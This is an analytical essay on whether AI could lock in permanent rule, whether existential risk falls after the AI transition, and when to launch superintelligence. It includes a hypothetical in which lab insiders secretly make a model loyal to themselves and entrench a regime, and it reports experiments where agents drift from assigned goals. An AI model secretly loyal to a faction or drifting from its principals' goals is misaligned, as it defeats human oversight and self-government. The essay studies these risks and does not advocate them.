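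### Events with lasting effects

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill turns from what is feasible to what might happen. He responds to the view that the effects of anything short of extinction will "wash out" over a long enough future. An event would be a counterexample if it could easily have gone differently and its effects last for much of civilisation's lifetime and predictably make the future better or worse.

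MacAskill thinks history could settle down even though it has been in constant flux so far, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before coming to rest in one slot. The table pairs the main causes of change today with developments that he thinks could weaken them.

| Why societies change today | What could weaken this cause |
|---|---|
| Officials reinterpret or disobey the rules | AGI that enforces a fixed constitution |
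| Rulers and voters die | Indefinite lifespans, for people or digital minds |
| New generations reject old values | The power to design the preferences of new beings |
| People change their minds | Precise editing of one's own beliefs and desires |
| New technology and disasters upset plans | Technology so advanced that little remains to discover |
| Countries and ideologies compete | Concentration of power in one country or group |
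| States conquer one another | Territory that is far easier to defend than to attack |

These mechanisms differ in strength. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg estimating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Long life would therefore do little to keep a regime in power without some protection against coups and wars. Designing new beings looks much more effective. A dictator whose citizens were all built to admire him would not need to spy on them. A well-meaning democracy could make a similar mistake by giving its own moral opinions to every new AI citizen. This would stop moral progress if that progress depends on young people who disagree with their elders.

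MacAskill thinks several of these developments could arrive this century because AI may produce them in quick succession. When he wrote, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In a summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three. A country with even a small lead could then come to dominate all the others.

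Leaders would also have new reasons to entrench themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagines the past century's technology arriving within a decade, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts little more than a day. A government facing such rapid change might want mass surveillance just to survive the next few years. Leaders who expected to live for centuries would gain more from staying in power, and superintelligent advisers could tell them how.

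Even the ownership of distant stars could be decided early. MacAskill estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to galaxies beyond it, would take about as much energy as the sun gives off in minutes or hours. Whether the first claimants could keep these stars indefinitely depends on whether space warfare favours defenders, which Carlsmith considered uncertain.

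MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That is a large change for one century, but on his estimate most of the uncertainty would remain, with the standard deviation at 82% of its present size.

He also points out that people who worry about AI takeover have already accepted part of his argument. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. Calling this a loss for the distant future requires judging that its civilisation would be worse than a human one. Someone who makes that judgement has no obvious reason not to compare a US-led future with a Chinese-led one.

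### From a seizure of power to permanent rule

A hypothetical case shows how a danger of the transition can become a danger of the settled world. Two laboratories are racing, and four senior people at the leading one secretly make its newest model loyal to themselves. The other laboratory will have an equally good model in eight months, so the four will lose their advantage if they do nothing. So far the danger is entirely transitional, because it exists only while one laboratory is ahead.

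They use the eight months to sabotage their rival's training runs and to persuade a frightened government to put every large data centre under their management. By the end of the second year, nobody outside the group of four has comparable AI. But the four still depend on human soldiers, engineers and power-station staff, and on one another, so a mutiny or a quarrel could remove them from power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* opens its own fictional scenario with a similar race, in which one company's AI learns to do AI research in 2029 while competitors follow closely.

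Over the next four years, the regime's leaders replace the soldiers and engineers with machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that surveillance can also catch bioterrorists and people plotting coups, which gives the leaders a respectable public reason for the change. They write a charter that reserves all major decisions for themselves and their chosen successors. Every new AI system learns to enforce the charter and to test other systems for loyalty to it. By the sixth year, AI does all the work that keeps the regime in power.

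The danger stops being transitional at some point during those four years, when the regime no longer needs the conditions that brought it to power. The regime began with a temporary lead and depended on confusion and haste. At that stage, a rival that caught up or a public with time to organise could have ended it. By the sixth year no rival is left, and slower change helps the regime because it brings fewer surprises.

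The point of no return may come earlier than that. If nobody is strong enough at the end of the second year to stop the regime from replacing its soldiers, the outcome is already settled, even though the regime could not yet survive a mutiny. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can hold power for 10 years may use that time to secure the next 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. It doesn't need the technology for permanent rule at the start, as long as it can stay in power until the technology exists.

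A tyranny can be permanent only if its risk of losing power falls fast enough for the cumulative risk to stay finite, and the same condition applies to a civilisation's survival. Suppose a regime has a 20% chance of losing power in the first 10 years, 10% in the next 20, 5% in the next 40, and so on, with the risk halving each time the period doubles. Its chance of never losing power is then about 65%. If each stage instead carried a 20% risk, the regime would have an 11% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and no chance of lasting forever.

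The group rules permanently only if it succeeds at every step. Suppose it has a 5% chance of seizing the leading model, then a 40% chance of eliminating its rivals, a 50% chance of replacing the people it depends on, and finally that 65% chance of never falling. Its chance of permanent rule is then about 1 in 150, compared with 1 in 20 for the seizure alone. Halving any one of the four chances would halve the result.

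Most harm done during the transition doesn't carry over into the later world. Suppose AI puts 30% of workers out of a job within three years, and their incomes then recover as they find other work or governments share out the gains from AI. If the gap between their incomes and what they would have had otherwise halves every five years, a sixteenth of it is left after 20 years and less than a millionth after a century. Many people suffer badly and some never recover, but their great-grandchildren live much as they would have anyway.

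This case differs because nobody gains the power to make the damage last. The slump could still do lasting harm if, for example, it led desperate voters to elect a government that abolishes elections, or families to sell their shares to pay the rent just before wages lose their value for good. The unemployment might also be permanent if AI went on to do nearly all work.

### Would it really last?

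The economist Robin Hanson suspects that a world government would decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* he compares governments with large software systems, whose parts become more dependent on one another as programmers add features, until replacing the system costs less than changing it. He sees similar patterns in legal codes, old firms and empires. Some historical evidence supports this view. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* describes a study of 324 pre-modern states, whose risk of ending rose steeply over roughly their first two centuries and then levelled off.

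An institution that faces a constant risk of collapse is unlikely to last for the time spans in the lock-in argument unless that risk is tiny. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk below about 1 in 1.4 million. Finnveden and colleagues reply that past states failed for reasons AI could remove, such as invasion, disloyal troops and quarrels over succession. This is a good answer to objections that rest only on past collapses, such as the fall of Rome.

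It is a weaker answer to Hanson, because complexity can build up even when everyone is loyal. A regime could avoid this buildup by freezing its laws and technology, but it would then be less prepared for anything new. The decay objection therefore counts more against a regime that wants to grow and adapt than against a stagnant one. Hanson has since become more worried, and admits in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had missed the most worrying case, a world government that is competent and has bad values.

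Hanson's other objection is that values drift. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. This shows that long life alone isn't enough to lock in values. But the lock-in argument also relies on institutions being able to restart their founders and have them inspect their successors, which no city can do.

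Experiments on current AI give some support to both sides. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it examined drifted more from their goals when they had to adapt over long periods under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each model ran a simulated investment fund and was told to maximise profit, but it also received messages urging it to favour companies with low emissions. All but the oldest model kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds.

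Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from the oldest one after it had drifted. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. This supports resetting systems often, because a model with a clean history stayed on course. It also reveals a problem for AI systems that supervise one another, since a supervisor has to read at least some of the record it is checking. Nobody built these models to keep a goal for centuries, so they are weak evidence about systems that a rich and patient regime might design.

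The lock-in argument is weakest on rivals. Finnveden and colleagues explain how a dominant institution could stay dominant, but they assume that one exists. Hanson doubts that any single power will suddenly take over the world. Even if one did, he expects it to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is a reason to doubt that its rule would last forever, but it isn't much comfort, because the regime would already have ruled for thousands of times longer than humans have existed.

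If no power takes over, competition could shape the future instead. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding when the ones listed before it do not, there is a one in eight chance that none of them holds.

Competition could still lock in a way of life that nobody chose. Assadi gives the example of farming, which spread because farmers could support larger populations and win fights over land, even though early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers. Industry later changed farming societies. If technology stopped advancing, whatever way of life was dominant then might remain so indefinitely.

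Later inventions are the remaining way an entrenched regime might fall. Printing helped Protestantism to spread, and a future technology might likewise help a regime's opponents. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a regime with most of the world's resources and unlimited loyal AI could adopt or suppress any useful invention. But nobody can know in advance what those inventions will be. Their main uncertainty about outside attack is cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage to a highly centralised system. A regime could ban research to protect itself, but it might then be stuck on Earth when the planet becomes uninhabitable in one or two billion years.

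A society that escapes lock-in once can still fall into it later. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a state it never leaves should expect to enter one eventually. That is a reason to care about which stable states are good, as well as how to avoid the bad ones. MacAskill has suggested institutions that would limit competition between values and give humanity centuries to reflect before it commits itself. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect such a period could itself become permanent.

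## Whether the danger falls once the transition is over

A civilisation that survives the transition may still face a serious risk of destruction in every later century. The *time of perils hypothesis* is the more hopeful view that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives this limited period. People often credit the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many planets invent technology that could destroy them, and that some learn to limit it while others perish.

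The value of surviving the transition depends on whether the danger falls afterwards. If it does, civilisation could last for millions of years, but if the danger stays high, a later catastrophe will probably end civilisation within a few centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction makes reducing that risk more important only if the danger later falls. His argument is compatible with his opponents' moral view that a future is better the more good lives it contains, so they disagree mostly about arithmetic and forecasting.

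### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

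If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four times as much as a single century, compared with 999 times as much if r is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, while every later century stays as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Anyone who survives gets this century's value, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which comes to v/r in total. The gain is

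f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how large the risk is. At r = 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, and surviving is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. At r = 2%, the same cut raises the chance of survival only from 98% to 98.2%, but surviving is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century, because the same danger would return in the next.

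High risk more clearly makes reducing risk less valuable if people measure progress in percentage points. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth half a century at r = 2% but only a twentieth of a century at r = 20%.

Thorstad then gives the model assumptions more favourable to reducing risk. If the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v at r = 20%. If value grows with the square of time instead, the cut is worth 4.5v, and if it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, 60.5v. These gains are much larger for people who think the risk is low. At r = 0.02%, the cut with squared growth is worth about 5 million v. At r = 20%, even lowering the risk in every future century at once doesn't help much. A 10% cut in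 all of them is worth about 0.6v, and a 90% cut is worth 45v.

A sudden jump in value would change these results. One critic of Thorstad's argument pointed out that humanity now uses so little of the sun's energy that later centuries might be worth more than a billion times as much as this one. If every later century is worth a billion v and the risk stays at 20% forever, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 80 million v, even though civilisation would probably last only a few centuries. Thorstad's conclusion therefore requires value to grow slowly as well as risk to stay high, and an AI-driven industrial boom could make value grow quickly.

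### How short and how safe

To represent a time of perils, Thorstad lets the risk stay at r for N centuries and then fall to a lower level, s, for good. The safe future that follows is worth S = v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first term is at most f × v, the gain in the simple model, so any astronomical value must come from the second. The second term is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period and by the value of the safe future.

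The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, in multiples of v, when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% a century. The last row extends Thorstad's calculation to a much safer future.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
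| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001% | 16,000 | 8,200 | 2,700 | 290 | 0.5 |

Reducing risk now has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, even a later risk of one in a million adds little value, because a civilisation would almost certainly not survive to reach it. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts for a weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make the remaining days pleasant.

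Someone who expects the danger to end soon can consistently hold the ordinary intuition that a high risk makes cutting it by a given fraction more valuable. If the danger lasts for two centuries, the second term is about eight times as large at r = 20% as at r = 2%. In general, the term is largest when r equals 1/N, where N is the number of centuries the danger lasts.

For humanity to last a very long time, the risk after the transition has to be lower than many people realise. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years, reducing existential risk by one part in 100 million would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that this reduction sounds small only because it refers to cumulative risk, meaning the risk over the whole billion years. To have even a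 one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the average risk below about two in a million per century, which is roughly 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20% per century.

Ord agrees that humanity has to lower the risk and then keep it low. He points out that very low extinction rates do occur in nature. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, though nautiluses, unlike humans, cannot build weapons. One of his proposals is a constitution for humanity that would keep cumulative existential risk finite by giving each generation a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget.

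### Reasons to expect safety

The most compact case for a fall in risk comes from Carl Shulman, one of the three people who wrote *AGI and Lock-In*. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes his seven reasons for thinking that the rate of existential catastrophe will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Four of them are about withstanding particular disasters:

- A rich and technologically advanced civilisation could survive any natural disaster.
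- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation everywhere could stop an engineered pathogen from spreading.
- Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could get through the nuclear winter.
- Cheap local production would shorten supply chains, so that industry could regrow after a disruption.

The other three would protect against many dangers. Settlements in space would survive a disaster on one planet. Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, among other things. Advanced technology would make stable policies possible, such as a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction, enforced by AI police for billions of years. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable condition and then to stay there, much as in the lock-in argument.

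Some of these reasons matter more than others. Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, and natural disasters account for so little of it that making civilisation immune to them would barely change the total. Protection against pathogens would matter much more, because Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30. Defences that work against any airborne or waterborne germ would be especially useful, since nobody would have to predict which one an attacker might build.

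Thorstad has a general reason to doubt that the danger will fall after the transition. People who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new inventions, but future inventions will be more powerful still. By the same reasoning, the danger should keep growing unless protection improves faster than the means of destruction.

He doubts that space settlement will help soon enough. A superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth could surely deal with a few colonists on Mars, and people who could release a pathogen on every continent could probably send it to another planet. Settlements many light years apart would have years of warning, but building them would take millennia, so they could not keep the time of perils short. One commenter replied that an AI able to wipe out people on several planets could also protect them if it were aligned. This reply is sound, but the protection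 would then come from aligned AI rather than from space settlement.

Another hope is that humanity will become wiser. Ord writes of civilisation acquiring virtues such as patience and unity, as a person does while growing up. Thorstad tries to measure how much unity could help. A country with 5% of the world's people that began to act for everyone would have 20 times as many people to protect, and so at most 20 times as much reason to reduce existential risk. He thinks the hypothesis needs a far larger change than that. But this calculation leaves out much of what unity would do. A world government would have more reason to prevent nuclear war, and it would also have no rival state to fight.

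Thorstad considers the existential risk Kuznets curve one of the best arguments that the danger will fall. He objects that Aschenbrenner's original draft made consumption the source of danger, whereas most people who are pessimistic about existential risk worry about technology. The later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely meets this objection, because its hazard rises with the level of technology. His other objections still apply. He argues that safety research can itself be dangerous, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. He also doubts, as others do, that separate countries would spend enough on safety.

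His verdict has become milder. In an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he called the hypothesis "probably false". In the later version, he describes the arguments for it as inconclusive. Neither verdict covers AI, which he sets aside in a footnote to the later version as too large a subject for one paper. That leaves out Shulman's strongest reasons, since the AI guard and the AI police are what could reduce many different risks together and keep them low.

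### AI as a permanent guard

David Bernard examined the AI version of the hypothesis for Rethink Priorities in 2023. He lists 18 premises that someone may need in order to conclude that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable. If all 18 were necessary and independent, the chance that all were true would be about 0.0004% if each had a 50% chance of being true, and 0.56% if each had a 75% chance. Bernard offers these figures only as an illustration and warns that multiplying a long list of uncertain steps can be misleading.

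Most of the 18 premises aren't about whether the danger falls. Some say that the danger is high today, and others that future lives will be good or that their number matters morally. Only five concern the fall itself:

- Aligned AI can deal with the other existential risks.
- It also prevents anyone from deploying a dangerous misaligned AI later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actor ever gains control of it.
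- No unknown danger destroys civilisation first.

If these five premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the probability that the danger falls would be about 24%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. The true figure could be higher, because the truth of one premise makes others more likely. For example, an AI able to prevent engineered pandemics would probably also be good at finding a rogue AI. The figure could also be lower, because the words "indefinitely" and "ever" make the premises that contain them hard to satisfy.

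Bernard describes several ways the risk might not fall. AI might make people richer without making them safer. It might speed up bioengineering more than it improves defences. Stopping every possible attacker might take more surveillance than people would tolerate. Developers might have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it aligned, leaving it too weak to prevent a war between great powers. In most of these cases the AI works as intended but doesn't provide enough protection.

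Even an AI capable of protecting humanity could fail to do so if its values became fixed too early. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider an economy in which AI has taken over the main decisions and the hazard of extinction rises with consumption. Growth might bring new weapons, build up pollutants that nobody yet recognises as poisonous, or leave people without a sense of purpose. A society that noticed the rising hazard would spend more on safety, as it does on the Kuznets curve. But if the AI's values became fixed before anyone discovered that growth was dangerous, the AI might spend nothing on safety. The hazard would then keep rising with consumption, and extinction would be certain in the long run. Humanity would also die out eventually in a milder version where the hazard rises only to a ceiling.

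Growiec and Prettner expect a better outcome if the AI is *corrigible*, by which they mean that it can revise its goals as people learn more without letting those goals drift. However, discovering that a pollutant kills people is a change in belief, and an AI that had always valued human survival could act on it without new values. Their result is therefore most convincing when the fixed goals leave out something people need, such as a purpose in life. They describe one way the risk could fail to fall but don't estimate how likely that is.

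### Acting on a small chance

Some of Thorstad's opponents reply that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of an enormously valuable future is enough to make the stakes high on average. In the table above, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16,000v if the danger lasts for two centuries and then falls to one in a million. A 1% chance that this is true contributes 160v, while a 99% chance of the simple model contributes about 0.1v.

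Thorstad calls this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. His first objection is that anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes. He invents one in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would give it a probability below 10^(−100). People need evidence before they give a scenario even a 1% chance, because there are far too many competing scenarios for each to get that much.

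Thorstad also points out that the strong version of the hypothesis requires existential risk to be around 10 to 20% this century, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. He doesn't find it obvious that all of this together deserves a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000.

Thorstad's last objection is that repeating the gambit can erase a project's apparent advantage. Suppose a project would be a billion times as valuable as the alternative if five disputed claims were all true, and worthless otherwise. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being true, the project's expected value is only a tenth of the alternative's. He calls this approach "shedding zeroes", and it doesn't require any single objection to be decisive.

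Yetter-Chappell, who finds Shulman's case reasonably plausible, answers that Thorstad treats his own starting assumptions as the default and asks only the other side for evidence. The comparison with carols is unfair to Shulman because he gives a mechanism for each of his claims, such as detectors that catch a pathogen early, while nobody has offered one for the carols.

Assuming that the risk won't fall is also a strong claim. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so the risk of extinction must have been low for nearly all of that time. If it is now 20% a century, it has recently jumped, and the simple model assumes that it will stay at its new level forever. Humanity would then have about one chance in 800 of lasting another 3,000 years. A fall after the jump doesn't seem strange enough, compared with a permanent plateau, to justify starting odds of 100,000 to one against it. But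 the hypothesis requires an extremely large and lasting fall, and human history provides very little evidence about how likely that is.

Someone who gave equal chances to a permanent 20% risk and to a fall to 0.1% after two centuries would value a 10% cut in this century's risk at about 8v, and nearly all of that value would come from the possibility that the risk falls. If the same person were alive two thousand years from now, they should be 98% confident that the risk had fallen, because few civilisations would last that long at a permanent 20% risk. This is no comfort today, because the inference depends on surviving those two thousand years, which nobody can yet observe.

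It also matters whether the risk stays low after it falls. Thorstad notes that it could drop and then rise again from time to time. If it settled at 0.01% a century, but every tenth century carried a risk of 20%, the expected future would be worth 49 centuries, compared with about 10,000 if the risk stayed at 0.01%.

### One transition after another

If the world never settled and one transition led to another, we would expect the danger to flare up regularly. Jan Kulveit predicted "multiple AI transitions" in the title of a 2023 post listed on the EA Forum. Bernard allows that humanity might use aligned AI to survive the present danger and then fail to get past another great filter. Thorstad sees no reason to think that today's destructive technologies are the last that will be invented.

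Growiec and Prettner give a reason to expect the danger to recur even after a successful transition. An AI that runs the economy will probably improve its own software or build a more powerful successor, and each new version may interpret its goals slightly differently. If so, aligning the first superintelligence would not be enough, because later versions would have to be aligned too.

How bleak this view is depends on how many dangerous steps there are and whether they get safer. If a new technology brought a 10% risk of extinction every thousand years forever, the expected future would be worth 99 centuries, and extinction would eventually be certain. If there were only five such steps, humanity would have a 59% chance of surviving them all. If the steps never stopped, but the first carried a 10% risk and each later one was half as risky as the one before, the chance of surviving them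 all would be about 81%. A civilisation can therefore have a good chance of surviving without ever reaching a stable state, provided that it gets better at making these transitions safely.

The danger may fall somewhat, because each transition leaves behind better tools and more experience, and because the number of dangerous technologies left to discover may be limited. But experience with one technology may help little with the next. For example, a society that had spent centuries learning to control AI might be careless about a discovery in physics that it had no reason to fear.

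Shulman's argument from stability doesn't settle the question, because extinction and permanent tyranny would be stable too. Suppose that in each century the world has a 5% chance of reaching lasting safety and a 1% chance of going extinct, and otherwise continues as before. The probability that it ends up safe is then 83%. If the two chances were swapped, it would be 17%. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect safety unless safety is easier to reach than disaster.

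### When civilisation has to start again

Humanity might also survive the transition and then have to repeat it, which is the main concern of MacAskill's draft. He calls a disaster that sets technology back by at least a century, without killing everyone, a *catastrophic setback*. Even if 99.9% of the population died, he thinks the chance that survivors would eventually regain today's technology is well over 95%. They would then face the alignment problem again, and he calls the extra existential risk from repeating the transition "Sisyphus risk".

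Each attempt to get through the dangerous period is a run. An existential catastrophe happens during a run with probability p. If civilisation avoids one, a setback follows with probability q, and otherwise civilisation reaches lasting safety. Let E be the probability that an existential catastrophe ever happens. After a setback civilisation is back where it started and faces E again, so

E = p + (1 − p)q × E

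and therefore

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

If p and q are both 10%, E is 0.1/0.91, or about 11%, so the possibility of setbacks adds about one percentage point to the original 10%. If q were 50%, E would be about 18%, and if q were close to 100%, civilisation would keep repeating the dangerous period until it failed. The model assumes that lasting safety is possible, so it isn't evidence that the danger will fall, but it does show how much risk could remain even if the danger falls.

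Setbacks matter most for disasters that would kill many people but probably not everyone. Ord estimates that nuclear war has about a 0.1% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of AGI sets civilisation back, and a 10% existential risk as civilisation redevelops. The setback would add 5% of 10%, or about 0.5%, bringing nuclear war's total contribution to about 0.6%, six times the direct figure.

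Reducing p usually lowers E by much more than reducing q does. When both are 10%, cutting p by one percentage point lowers E by about 1.1 points, while cutting q by one point lowers it by about 0.11. This is because civilisation faces p in every run, including the first, while a setback does existential harm only by causing another run, which will probably end well. The comparison reverses only if q is already very high, above 91% when p is 10% or above 75% when p is 50%. These comparisons assume equal changes in percentage points, which may not be equally hard to achieve.

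It is uncertain how likely a setback is after AGI. MacAskill considers a pandemic that only isolated groups survive, a nuclear war fought with much larger arsenals, and a failed AI takeover that wrecks the power grid. He also imagines a slower setback, in which a frightened public bans advanced AI and the birth rate keeps falling, until in 2400 the remaining few hundred million people can no longer make computer chips. A commenter objected that robots don't catch diseases or need farms, so a civilisation with human-level robots might recover from a pandemic without losing its technology. This objection is strong for the pandemic but weaker for a war, because the robots and their factories would be targets.

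A second run at the transition, after a setback, might be easier or harder than the first. Survivors with a full account of how to align AI would have a large advantage, but MacAskill expects most of that knowledge to disappear. Some drives lose data after a few years without power, old chips fail, and few people have the practical experience that research papers leave out. Others are more hopeful, because people can copy a small library of papers cheaply and later generations would search hard for anything an advanced civilisation had left behind. MacAskill also believes today's society is handling AI unusually well compared with other societies, which he expects would handle it poorly. If the first run carries a 5% risk, later runs carry a 20% risk, and the chance of a setback is 10%, setbacks add about two percentage points of risk, which is 40% of the original risk.

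How much risk a second run would add also depends on why the first was risky. If alignment is either solvable by ordinary effort or not, and people don't know which, then solving it once shows that a later civilisation could probably solve it again, so a second run would add almost no risk. But if success depends partly on luck, such as who happens to lead the most important laboratory, a later civilisation would have to be lucky again, and past success is only weak reassurance. For example, someone who thought the risk per run was equally likely to be 0 or 20% would start with an average of 10%, and surviving the first run would lower it only to 8.9%.

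## What the distinction implies for the pace of AI development

If aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers, every year without it adds state risk that an earlier launch would have avoided. But launching it is also dangerous, and another year of safety research may make the launch safer. Whether to go faster or slower depends on which effect is larger.

### When another year of waiting pays

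In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a rule for when to launch superintelligence. His model assumes that a successful launch ends all existential risk and that a failed launch is an existential catastrophe. As Bostrom (2026) summarises the rule in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

Let d be the background hazard rate and p the probability that a launch would fail. The chance that humanity survives until year t and then launches successfully is

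e^(−dt) × (1 − p)

Each further year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion d. If safety research makes p fall at a rate r, the same year raises the second factor by a proportion r × p/(1 − p). Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss:

r × p/(1 − p) > d

The two sides are equal when p = d/(d + r), and that is the time to launch.

Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and each year of research cuts the launch risk by a tenth. By this rule, people should launch once the launch risk is down to about 1%. At that point, another year of research would lower the launch risk by 0.1 percentage points but add 0.1 points of background risk.

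The table applies the rule to a launch that would carry a 20% risk today. In every row, research lowers that risk by 10% a year.

| Background risk per year | Launch when the risk reaches | Years of waiting | Total risk, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 | 3.8% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 | 15.6% |
| 2% | 16% | 2 | 19.5% |
| 3% | 22% | 0 | 20% |

If the background risk never fell, even a very dangerous launch would be better than never launching, because a constant risk makes extinction certain in the end. But this relies on a successful launch making the world safe, which is uncertain (see the previous section). If success only halved a background risk of 0.1% a year, and people valued the future by its expected length, they should wait until the launch risk had fallen to about 0.5%.

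The rule also implies different launch points for different actors. A government that believes it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch at a risk of almost 9% if it considered only its own survival. Giving that government a better safety technique could lead it to launch sooner, while humanity as a whole still had reason to wait.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance of catastrophe from a superintelligence built in 2022 at 50%, and offers a guess that each year of alignment research lowers it by about one percentage point. By Ord's estimates, which the paper uses, natural disasters add 0.0001 percentage points of existential risk a year, and nuclear war and climate change add about 0.001 points each. If these were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove several hundred times as much risk as it added.

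The best argument for hurrying is that an aligned superintelligence would make later transitions to other dangerous technologies safer. Synthetic biology or nanotechnology, for example, might one day let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. However, Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics, about 1 in 30 over a century, averages only 0.03 percentage points a year. The argument therefore favours speed only if this danger is much larger than Ord thinks, or if a year of alignment research reduces the risk from AI by far less than one percentage point. The second is quite possible, since the one-point figure is a guess.

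### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom reaches much shorter delays because he asks instead when superintelligence should arrive for the good of people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill them anyway, and a successful operation would give them many more years. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to play is safe.

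He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

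(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread. It applies only if the alternative is never to launch, so it isn't a reason to launch at a 90% risk that research could soon reduce. When Bostrom lets people choose the date, his formula closely resembles Binder's. If m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

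(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If people can expect to live another 40 years, their annual risk of death, m₀, is 2.5%. If research again lowers the launch risk by 10% a year, they should launch once that risk falls to about 19%, compared with about 1% in Binder's example. Starting from a launch risk of 20%, they would wait eight months instead of 29 years.

Nearly all of that difference comes from the hazard in the formula. Bostrom uses the hazard that individuals face, whereas Binder's 0.1% is a hazard for humanity. Ageing is a large state risk for each person, but it is hardly an existential risk because new generations replace those who die.

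By Bostrom's formula, a long delay makes sense only when the initial launch risk is high and safety research lowers it neither very quickly nor very slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and research lowers it by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because people would die faster than the launch became safer. At 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years. At 90% a year, it is only 20 months, because the work is soon done.

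People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, since they give less weight to the extra centuries of life a successful launch could bring. A discount rate of 3% a year lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 15% and lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life today, the acceptable risk rises to 25% and the wait disappears, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

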